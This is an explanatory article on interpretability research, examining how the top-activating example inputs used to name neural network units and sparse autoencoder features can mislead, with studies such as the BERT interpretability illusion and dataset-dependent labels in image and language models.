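# How example inputs can mislead us about what a neural network representation encodes

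## How a representation is read from example inputs

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Training determines how the network computes them, but nobody labels what they stand for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out. Researchers use the word *representations* for a network's internal states that carry content about the input or the world. A simple and popular way to find that content is to collect the inputs that make one of the numbers high and look for what they have in common.

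Researchers were reading representations from example inputs before today's language models existed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus inspected an image network and found early layers that detected edges and deeper layers that responded to more complex patterns. In 2015 and 2016, other researchers inspected neurons in text networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation. Nobody had programmed the networks to form such neurons, so it seemed that training alone could produce parts with meanings people recognise.

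### Units, activations and features

According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, people know the exact mathematics of a trained network, since each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but they don't know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

A *unit* is any single quantity inside a network to which someone gives a meaning. The simplest example is a neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In an image network, a channel repeats one such calculation at every position in the image. A direction is a weighted mix of many neurons. A unit's *activation* is its value for a given input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a unit in a language model has one activation per token. A researcher can score a whole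 passage by the unit's highest activation on any token in it.

Many neurons are *polysemantic*: they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward to name. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a hypothesis that would explain why. On this view, known as superposition, a network stores more items than it has neurons by giving each item its own direction, which works as long as few items are active at once. The usual tool for finding such directions is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give its two steps as

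f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one layer of the model, f is a much longer list, typically of 16,384 to 262,144 entries, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x from f. The SAE learns the matrices W and the offsets b, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes x̂ closer to x and penalises activity in f, so typically fewer than 1% of the entries in f are above zero on any input. Each entry of f is a *feature*, and counts as a unit like any other.

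A feature is part of the SAE, which only approximates the model. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Neurons are also still an alternative to SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features.

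Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions, SAE dictionary items and the nodes of circuits among its meanings, and treats the SAE sense as dominant. Some people also use the word for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) attribute this confusion to machine learning researchers often skipping a distinction that philosophers draw between the *vehicle* of a representation (the internal part) and its *content* (what the part represents). A unit is a vehicle, and example inputs are evidence about its content.

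### From ten passages to a name

Take an invented unit in a language model. A researcher runs a million passages through the model, records the unit's activation at every token, sorts the passages from highest to lowest and prints the top ten. These are the unit's *top-activating examples*. The first five look like this, with the most active token in italics:

| Passage | Activation |
|---|---|
| Preheat the oven to 180 *degrees* and grease a tin | 9.4 |
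| Roast at 200 *degrees* until the skin crisps | 9.1 |
| Turn the oven down to 150 *degrees* for the last hour | 8.9 |
| Bake at 350 *degrees* for forty minutes | 8.8 |
| A cool oven, about 120 *degrees*, dries the fruit slowly | 8.6 |

The other five passages are similar. The researcher writes "oven temperatures" next to the unit and moves on. That phrase is a *description*, a statement in ordinary language of what the unit responds to. The ten passages are *example inputs*, the human-readable evidence for the description.

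A description's predictions can fail in two ways. If the unit does not respond to "bake at gas mark 4", which fits the description, that is a *miss*. If it responds to "the yacht lay at 46 degrees north", which does not fit, that is an *unexplained response*. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats these as Type I and Type II errors of the description. A researcher can also test the unit without a description, by writing a hundred new passages that resemble the ten examples. If the unit responds to 70 of them, its *sensitivity* is 70%.

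Published readings resemble the invented one. Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which a reader would label mathematics, and another active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests typing errors. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one feature that responded to mentions of two Nintendo game systems and another that responded to the first number in a sports score. Some lists are less clear. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), one feature's strongest tokens over 50 examples were easy to read as symbolic mathematics. Another feature responded to "think", "formula", "remember" and "must", along with common function words, and the paper describes its reading of that feature as suggestive.

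Instead of searching for an example, a researcher can build one, called a *generated input*. For an image unit, the usual procedure starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, under some constraint that keeps the picture from turning into static. The result is called a feature visualization. For text, a language model can write passages meant to activate the unit. Generated inputs aren't limited to what a corpus happens to contain, but they depend on the constraint or on the language model used to produce them.

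Language models now write most descriptions, because no team can read the examples for 262,144 features. One model, the "explainer", receives the top-activating examples and proposes a phrase, as GPT-4 did for some 300,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL. Another, the "scorer", then grades the phrase. Websites such as Neuronpedia show each feature's examples, phrase and score on one page. Kim and colleagues worry that the process is circular, because language models are checking language models, and they note that manual inspection in SAE studies typically covers around a hundred features. The explainer still infers a feature's meaning from examples, as the researcher did with ovens.

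### Three claims inside "encodes"

The claim that the invented unit encodes oven temperatures can mean that the unit responds to them, that its activation carries information about them, or that the model relies on the unit for that information. People easily confuse these claims, and the top ten passages seem to support all three equally well.

A unit can respond to something without carrying information about it. Imagine a unit with an activation of 5 on every token of every text. It responds to oven temperatures, and to everything else, so its activation is no help in telling whether a passage mentions one. The standard measure here is mutual information,

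I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

where Z is whether the passage mentions an oven temperature, h is the activation, and H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of 100 test passages mention an oven temperature, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. The constant unit removes none of that uncertainty and scores 0. A unit that is active on all 50 oven passages and on none of the others scores the full 1 bit. Now take a unit that is active on all 50 and on 25 others besides. It scores about 0.31 bits, less than a third of the maximum, and yet its top ten passages could be exactly the same as those of the perfect unit. (So could nobody's: a unit that goes silent on oven temperatures and is active everywhere else also carries 1 bit, and a list of top-activating examples would never reveal it.)

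Even when something carries information, that information may not be used. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, though nobody uses that information to navigate. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, imagine a rat searching a maze for food. The rat's brain holds detailed information about the texture of the walls, but the rat doesn't need it. Similarly, a unit in a network could track oven temperatures perfectly while all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing it would change nothing later in the network.

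To find out whether a model uses a unit, researchers change the unit's activation and watch the output. *Ablation* sets the activation to zero or to its average. *Steering* raises or lowers it to push the output in some direction. *Patching*, also called an interchange intervention, replaces the unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. Huang and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompt "The year after Y is". If a neuron encodes the year, then copying its activation from the prompt about 2000 into the prompt about 2023 should make the model answer 2001.

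Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that a real model doesn't necessarily use the information its neurons encode. They worked mainly with M-BERT, a multilingual language model that represents each word at each layer with 768 neurons, and looked for the neurons that matter for grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and number. Their data covered nine languages and thirteen attributes at three layers, in 156 combinations. They ranked the neurons by three methods. Linear trains a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the activations, and ranks neurons by the size of the probe's weights. Gaussian adds neurons one at a time, choosing whichever most improves a probabilistic classifier. Probeless, which they proposed, needs no classifier and compares a neuron's average value on, say, past-tense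 and present-tense words.

Gaussian's ranking worked best for reading the attribute off a small set of neurons. Even the linear classifier did better with Gaussian's first few neurons than with its own. Antverg and Belinkov then shifted the top-ranked neurons towards the values typical of another tense, gender or number, in English, French and Spanish. They counted how often the model's predicted word changed only in that respect, as when "makes" becomes "made". Gaussian came last in most of these comparisons. For number in Spanish at layer 12, shifting its neurons produced the intended change in 16% of predictions, compared with 23% for Linear's and 40% for Probeless's.

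Some of Probeless's lead may come from the experiment's design, because the shift moves each neuron along the same difference in averages that Probeless ranks by. Linear may also have benefited slightly, since its choices overlap with Probeless's more than Gaussian's do. Still, the method that was best at finding informative neurons was poor at finding the ones that change the output, and Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same. Their results also suggest that ablation alone can make neurons look unused when the model does use them. Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender at layer 2 led to errors on 49% of predictions, whereas ablating the same 50 by setting them to zero led to errors on 1%.

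### When a response is a mistake

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) turns this distinction into a set of tests in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding suggests that for a pattern of activations to represent a property, it should bear information about the property, and the system should use that information for its task. Harding also adds that the activations should be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

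The information criterion is the easiest to test, by training a probe and checking whether it predicts the property on inputs it was not trained on. Testing the use criterion requires an intervention that reduces what every plausible probe can recover about the property, leaves other properties alone, and harms the output in the expected way. In an example a referee gave Harding, a model has to continue "the man with the children", and puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing the information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead puts 99% on "was", its output has changed in a way that has nothing to do with number.

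Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher pushes the activations towards "noun", again leaving the rest alone, and checks whether BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

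This last criterion matters when reading examples because of what philosophers, after Jerry Fodor, call the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that a theory of representation has to say how a state can have a definite content when mistaken inputs also cause it. When the unit responds to the yacht at 46 degrees north, we can say that it means "oven temperature" and has made an error, or equally that it means "oven temperature or latitude" and has made none. If content is just whatever excites the unit, the unit can never be wrong, and every unexplained response becomes part of its meaning. Correlation also doesn't pick out a single level of description. Baker and colleagues give the example of the cells in visual cortex known as edge detectors. Judged by correlation alone, such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and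 a piece of texture, all at once.

More examples will not settle whether the unit's response to the yacht sentence is an error or our description of the unit is too narrow. Harding's approach suggests checking how the response affects the rest of the network. If the model predicts words about baking after the yacht sentence, and correcting the unit restores predictions about sailing, it is fair to call the response an error. If the rest of the network handles the sentence without trouble, the description was probably too narrow.

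Harding presents the criteria as building blocks, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and concedes that the tests are idealised. Researchers cannot train every plausible probe or hold every other property fixed, so in practice they train several probes and control for a finite list of properties, and the evidence for a representation comes in degrees. Philosophers also disagree about the conditions themselves. Yetman requires information that the system can exploit, that enables robust behaviour and that plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour, but argues against tying representation to success. Someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map, but gets lost in a regular way. In experiments, a system's use of a representation may therefore show up as systematic mistakes as well as good performance.

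### The six premises

We can now state what the researcher assumed in concluding from ten passages that "this unit encodes oven temperatures". Let P be the property in that description.

1. The examples share P.
2. The examples stand for everything that excites the unit.
3. P itself, and not something that accompanies it, causes the response.
4. The unit responds wherever P occurs.
5. The pattern comes from what the model learned, and not from the data or the viewer.
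6. The model uses the unit accordingly.

From the examples alone, a reader can check only the claim that they share P, and even that claim is weaker than it seems. The ten passages all mention oven temperatures, but they are also all about cooking, give the reader instructions, and contain the word "degrees" after a number. Any of these properties could be P, and the list gives no reason to prefer the one that came to mind first.

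The top examples may not represent the rest, because they are a tiny sample deliberately chosen for extreme activations. If the unit is active on 20,000 of the million passages, the top ten are 0.05% of them. The other active passages might be weather reports and latitudes with activations of 3 or 4, in which case the unit is polysemantic or its meaning is broader than ovens. In the earlier calculation, these were the 25 extra passages that reduced the unit's information by more than two-thirds.

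Finding what causes the response requires altering the inputs. For example, we can replace "180 degrees" with "gas mark 4" in the recipe, or keep "180 degrees" but use it for the angle of a turn. If the activation depends on the phrase and not on the cooking, ovens appeared in the examples only because they often occur with the phrase. The same problem can affect more abstract labels, such as "reasoning". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a feature whose examples read like step-by-step reasoning, but which responds just as strongly to a description of a sculpture that uses similar vocabulary.

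The list shows that strong responses go with oven temperatures, but premise 4 is the converse, that oven temperatures go with responses. A unit could fail to respond to nine out of ten recipes that give an oven temperature, and its top ten examples could still all contain one. SAEs have a known fault of this kind, which Kim and colleagues call feature absorption. A feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where another feature activates instead. Someone who looks only at inputs where the unit responded won't see these misses.

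The top examples for a unit also depend on the dataset. If the corpus is full of recipes, the top examples will be recipes, but the same unit might look like a unit for weather when run over a year of weather forecasts. Similarly, people gave the same direction in BERT quite different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people may also project familiar concepts onto a model that uses unfamiliar ones, and they note that even arbitrarily chosen directions can often be given a plausible interpretation. They recommend treating every description as a hypothesis until it has passed some further test, and regret that the field has so often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

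Example inputs give the least support to the premise about use, because they show what activates a unit but not how the unit affects the rest of the network. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that in image models, a coherent set of top-activating images may not establish that a feature influences the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. That correlation alone does not show that the feature is *about* the bridge, so the researchers who found it also steered it, holding its activation at ten times its maximum to see what the model would do.

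How many of the premises a person needs depends on their purpose. The sixth is unnecessary for flagging recipes in a stream of text, because an informative unit makes a good detector whether or not the model relies on it. But someone who wants to switch the unit off to stop the model from giving oven temperatures needs the sixth premise most, and ten passages about ovens provide almost no evidence for it.

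## How the choice of dataset changes the apparent meaning

The phrase "interpretability illusion" comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. In it, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) investigated whether single neurons in the last layer of BERT, the language model in Harding's example about waltzes, had meanings that people could recognise. They started with questions from Quora. The ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to encode song titles, or perhaps that way of phrasing a question.

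They then tested the same neuron, in the same model, on passages from Wikipedia and a collection of novels. The top Wikipedia sentences described events on particular dates, such as talks about a new stadium for Everton in June 2006 and an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. The top sentences from the novels described characters handling objects, such as pulling a document out of a briefcase or taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who had seen only one of the three lists would have had a clear description of neuron 221, but the three descriptions are unrelated.

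### The experiment

Bolukbasi and colleagues used four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 sentences from a random part of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. That makes 624,712 in all. BERT places a special marker in front of every sentence, and they took the 768 numbers that the final layer computes for this marker as a summary of the sentence. If x is that list of numbers, the activation of a direction v is

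v · x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₇₆₈x₇₆₈

For a neuron, the direction v has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the activation is one of the 768 numbers. Random directions, used for comparison, mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions.

Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences, noting whether at least three shared a pattern, such as a subject, a turn of phrase or a similar length. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, some contained the ten that most strongly activated a random direction, and others were drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or drawn at random.

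| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, so neuron 221 was not a freak.

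The random sentences show that the annotators weren't just making patterns up, since they rarely agreed on one when there was no reason for it to exist. The random directions are more troubling. Nobody has any reason to think that an arbitrary mix of 768 neurons means something, and yet its top ten sentences looked as coherent as a neuron's. The patterns were about as strong, too, covering 6.9 of the ten sentences on average for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. A coherent list therefore doesn't show that a researcher has picked out a special part of the model. (A random direction in a trained model still reflects what the model has learned, unlike a unit in an untrained network, which researchers have also tested.)

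The samples are small, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the BERT study gives no confidence intervals. A standard formula gives 95% intervals of about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. So the gap between top-activating and random sentences is unlikely to be due to chance, but neurons could be somewhat more or less coherent than random directions. The result also varied by corpus. Both annotators found a pattern in all 14 neuron sets from the two Wikipedia corpora, but in only three of the six from novels.

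It's also unclear how far the percentages apply to other units. The study used one summary of each sentence from the last layer, whereas researchers today mostly study units that have an activation for every token, often in a model's middle layers. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion also occurs there, but they did not run the full analysis.

### Why unrelated lists look coherent

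Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion: the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's space, sentences close together in that space resemble each other, and annotators see patterns too readily.

There is strong evidence that the corpora occupy separate regions. When the researchers mapped the 624,712 sentences in two dimensions, each corpus formed its own cluster, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from the 768 numbers representing it. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region for each corpus.

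They also compared how strongly the top ten sentences from different corpora activated each neuron. Across all neurons and pairs of corpora, the two activation ranges overlapped in 38% of cases, so quite unrelated sentences can activate a neuron to a similar degree. In the other 62%, even the weakest of one corpus's ten sentences activated the neuron more than the strongest of the other's. A list of top sentences doesn't show this difference, because every corpus has a top ten, even if nothing in the corpus activates the neuron very much.

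Separate regions explain why the lists differ, but not why each list has a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to the resemblance between neighbouring sentences. If the ten sentences at the edge of a region are close together, they will probably have something in common whether or not the direction means anything. To test this, they measured how similar the top ten were to each other and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours, then scored the overlap between the two distributions, where 1 would mean they were identical. Directions with a pattern scored 0.026 on average and directions without one scored 0.010. Both averages are tiny, but the difference between them is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004). Within individual corpora, the difference was statistically significant only for Quora and the novels. These scores are limited support for Bolukbasi and colleagues'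 conclusion that the patterns arise primarily from local closeness.

In the Quora data, a few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly. A question about a word in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 1%, and even 10%, of the sentences, so these outliers don't explain the whole effect.

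The annotators disagreed about 38% of the random sets. The most reserved annotator found 0.56 patterns per set, and the most enthusiastic found 1.6. These differences cast doubt on individual patterns, but they can't explain the main result, because the same annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model's space can hold a concept. If mathematics is a *global* concept, sentences about it become more common as you move along one particular direction from any starting sentence. If it is a *dataset-level* concept, this happens only in the region where one corpus lies. If it is a *local* concept, sentences about mathematics cluster together, but no direction steadily leads to more of them.

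On this view, neuron 221's song titles are at best a dataset-level concept. But the study found evidence that some global directions exist. The researchers sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups and counted how often a word occurred in each group. If the count rises or falls steadily through all five, the neuron tracks the word to some extent. They did this for all the neurons and 915 words and symbols that were common in every corpus. If the five counts were in random order, the probability of a steady rise or fall would be 2/5!, or 1.7%. Within a single corpus, the actual figure was between 23% and 30%.

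In 1.6% of the combinations, the word became steadily more common in all four corpora or steadily less common in all four. This is some 25 times the rate of about 0.06% that we would expect if the trends in the four corpora were unrelated. (The 1.7% chance rate applies to a single corpus.) Still, only about one in seventeen of the trends visible in a single corpus appeared in all four. The words and symbols with the most consistent trends were also not very interesting: the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was". Some of these trends may come from sentence length, since longer sentences contain more of almost every common word.

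Even when a neuron does follow a global direction, this may be hard to recognise from its top examples. The examples, like the ten oven passages, may share something other than the concept the neuron tracks. A direction can also combine many concepts. If it combines ten, the top examples might include one sentence for each and seem to have no pattern.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead attributes the BERT result to "subtle polysemanticity", which would mean that neuron 221 does respond to songs, dated events and people handling objects, and that each corpus reveals one part of its meaning. Shi and colleagues note that dependence on the corpus could explain some of the evidence that led people to believe in superposition. The random directions can't decide between these explanations, because if BERT stores many concepts in overlapping directions, a random direction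 will overlap slightly with many of them and also look polysemantic.

It would help to put the activations from all the corpora on one scale. Activations of BERT's neurons typically range from −1 to 1. If text about songs activated neuron 221 at 0.9 and text about briefcases only at 0.2, the briefcases would just be the strongest examples in the novels. If both reached 0.9, it would be more reasonable to call the neuron polysemantic.

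### Pool tables and horses

The same thing happens in image models, even when no person has to spot the pattern. Network Dissection labels neurons automatically, using a *probe dataset* of pictures in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. It finds the areas of each picture where a neuron is most active and gives the neuron the label whose outlines overlap most with those areas. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied this method to a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They labelled 123 neurons twice, once with the probe dataset ADE20k and once with Pascal.

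Sixty of the 123 neurons received very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 384 was labelled "washer" and "bicycle" respectively. Other neurons received similar labels, such as neuron 9, which was "plant" in one dataset and "potted-plant" in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the neurons with inconsistent labels might be polysemantic. They can't rule this out, but a neuron's score for the other dataset's label was usually below 0.04, the method's threshold for a match.

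The method follows a fixed rule, so overeager annotators can't be responsible here. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the pictures contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. The problem also affected directions trained to detect a particular concept. For each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" or "box", they trained one direction per dataset. Each direction was good at detecting its concept, but the two directions for the same concept had an average similarity of only 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The researchers recommend choosing probe pictures that resemble the ones the network was trained on.

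A larger probe dataset helps with part of this problem. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far the measured match between a neuron and a label can stray from the true one because the dataset is finite. One common measure of the match is the probability that the neuron is more active on a picture that shows the concept than on one that doesn't. With n pictures, a share ρ of which show the concept, and |C| candidate labels, the error is at most

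r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2ρ(1−ρ)n) )

for all the labels at once, with probability 1 − δ. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate labels and we want 95% confidence. For dogs, a dataset like Pascal, with about 10,000 pictures, gives an error of up to 0.07. ADE20k has almost twice as many pictures but so few dogs that the error could reach 0.23, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1.

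However, the formula assumes that all the pictures are drawn independently from the same source. More pictures like those in ADE20k would make the ADE20k label more certain without showing that Pascal gives a different one. Yan and colleagues also propose a practical test, which relabels the neuron on 100 random resamples of the probe dataset and reports the set of labels that keep coming up. This test also can't show that another dataset would give a different label, because every resample comes from the original pictures.

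### Too few pictures in the brain

Neuroscientists have had a similar problem with real neurons. *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (Quian Quiroga et al., 2005) reports recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In a typical session, the researchers showed a patient around 90 pictures and looked for cells that responded to any of them. One cell responded to several different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to hardly anything else in the set.

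The researchers warned against concluding that this cell stands for Jennifer Aniston alone. They could test only a tiny part of what the patient might recognise. They reasoned that if such a short search found one picture that activates the cell, there are probably others.

*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo et al., 2006) used the recordings to estimate that such a cell responds to roughly half a percent of the things a person might see. For someone who recognises 10,000 people and objects, that's 50 per cell. But in a session with 90 unrelated pictures, such a cell has a 64% chance of responding to none of them and a 29% chance of responding to exactly one. About four in five of the cells that respond to any picture would therefore seem to respond to only one person or object, although each responds to 50.

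### Does a broader corpus solve the problem?

Researchers can show a language model millions of passages, so one reply to the BERT study is to use a varied corpus. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, took their examples from The Pile, which combines web pages, computer code, books, academic writing and other sources. They argue that this may avoid the illusion, since a pattern that holds across varied text is more meaningful. Each of the 50 sets of top examples they checked drew on at least two of The Pile's sources, and most drew on four or more. They also chose neurons that promote one particular next word, which they expect to behave more consistently than most. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text.

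Broad corpora are now common. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024), which found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, took its text examples from The Pile and from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines a million chatbot conversations with web text.

Combining corpora doesn't guarantee a varied list, though. In the BERT study, the activation ranges of the top ten examples from two corpora didn't overlap 62% of the time. In those cases, merging the two corpora and taking the top ten would give the same list as using one of them alone. Keeping a separate list for each corpus, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, shows examples that the merged list would leave out.

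Some interpretations of a feature hold up when the dataset changes. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to respond to signs of hallucination, meaning claims the model had made up. This interpretation was based on RAGTruth, a dataset for studying such errors. The researchers also looked at the feature's strongest responses in 10,000 ordinary chatbot conversations and found the same pattern. This is good evidence for the interpretation, but it concerns only one feature, and the researchers' numerical test of the description used only RAGTruth.

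Other features transfer less well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable and found that they worked inconsistently across datasets. Probes trained directly on the model's activations were also inconsistent on new datasets, so the problem isn't due only to SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) investigated why classifiers built on SAE features did worse on new kinds of data. Removing features that seemed to rely on accidental correlations made up for only a small part of the drop. In one case, the main feature didn't work outside the original data.

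In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on four corpora: The Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code. An explainer described about 250 features, and a scorer graded the descriptions. The researchers then measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. They regard a share under 0.5 as poor. For the small model Pythia-160M, the share across corpora was between 0.03 and 0.15, depending on the scoring method. The ten features with the best descriptions differed even between The Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

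Drawing new examples from the same corpus often changed the scores about as much as switching corpora did. A good part of the instability is therefore probably noise, and it doesn't prove that features mean different things in different corpora. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the wording of the descriptions stayed similar even when the scores changed.

The clearest recent evidence comes from *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), which compares translations of the same sentences. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian through the model Gemma 3 27B. Serbian is well suited to this test because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, so the script can be changed without changing the words. Karne selected SAE features with descriptions about content, such as "Olympic athletes", that were active on both an English sentence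 and a Russian paraphrase of it. The table shows how often these features failed to activate on the same content in other forms.

| Layer | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The descriptions still have some value, since even in the worst case the features responded about two-thirds of the time. But by layer 53 they missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. Karne acknowledges that part of this gap comes from the selection, because a feature had to respond to English and Russian to be included. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets, where the gap grows from almost nothing at layer 16 to 35% more misses in Cyrillic at layer 53.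 Karne also recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that responded only earlier in the sentence would count as a miss.

A broad web corpus would probably not reveal these misses. Karne cites figures showing that English accounts for 40–45% of recent Common Crawl pages and Serbian for less than 0.3%, so a feature's top ten examples could easily contain no Serbian. Karne suggests drawing top examples from several languages, but has not yet tested whether that produces better descriptions.

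## The strongest responses and the rest of the range

A broader corpus changes which texts compete for a place in the top ten, but the list still comes from one end of the unit's range. Go back to the invented oven unit, which is active on 20,000 passages out of a million, and suppose that the corpus is as varied as anyone could want. A researcher who read all 20,000 might find this:

| Subject | Passages | Average activation | Total activation | Share of total |
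|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven temperatures | 1,000 | 7.0 | 7,000 | 14% |
| Football transfers | 9,000 | 3.0 | 27,000 | 54% |
| Court judgments | 5,000 | 2.0 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Software error messages | 5,000 | 1.2 | 6,000 | 12% |

If the strongest football passage reaches 5.9, the top 300 passages are all about ovens. But passages about ovens account for only 14% of the unit's total activation, and the top 20 account for less than 0.4%. Anyone who assumes that the unit is active only on oven temperatures will be wrong about 19 in 20 active passages. Counting only activations above 5.9 avoids this error but misses some recipes.

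Nothing about the way a neuron works rules this out. Because a neuron adds up weighted inputs, it can reach a middling value by many routes and a very high one by only a few. Imagine that cooking vocabulary adds 3, a number before "degrees" adds 3, and an instruction to the reader adds 3. A recipe with an oven temperature gets all 9, while a restaurant review, a weather report and a tax form get 3 each. The top examples have all three properties in common and the middle ones may have none. (In general, a function's maximum says little about its values elsewhere.)

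### What a weak response can mean

The unit in the table is *polysemantic*, because the weaker passages fall into groups unrelated to ovens. But we could keep every activation the same and change what the 19,000 weaker passages are about.

The inputs that activate a unit weakly might have no pattern. Then the unit has one meaning and a noisy lower range. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), some of this noise could come from a feature whose direction is slightly wrong. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) suggests that such a feature could behave inconsistently at low activations. For example, if an oven feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the model's direction for football, a passage with a strength of 10 along the football direction will activate the oven feature at 1.

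The weaker passages might instead be about simmering sauces, hot pans and a warm place for dough to rise. In that case the unit is *graded*, meaning it responds weakly to weak instances of the same thing. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, gives real examples. A neuron for Donald Trump responds more weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

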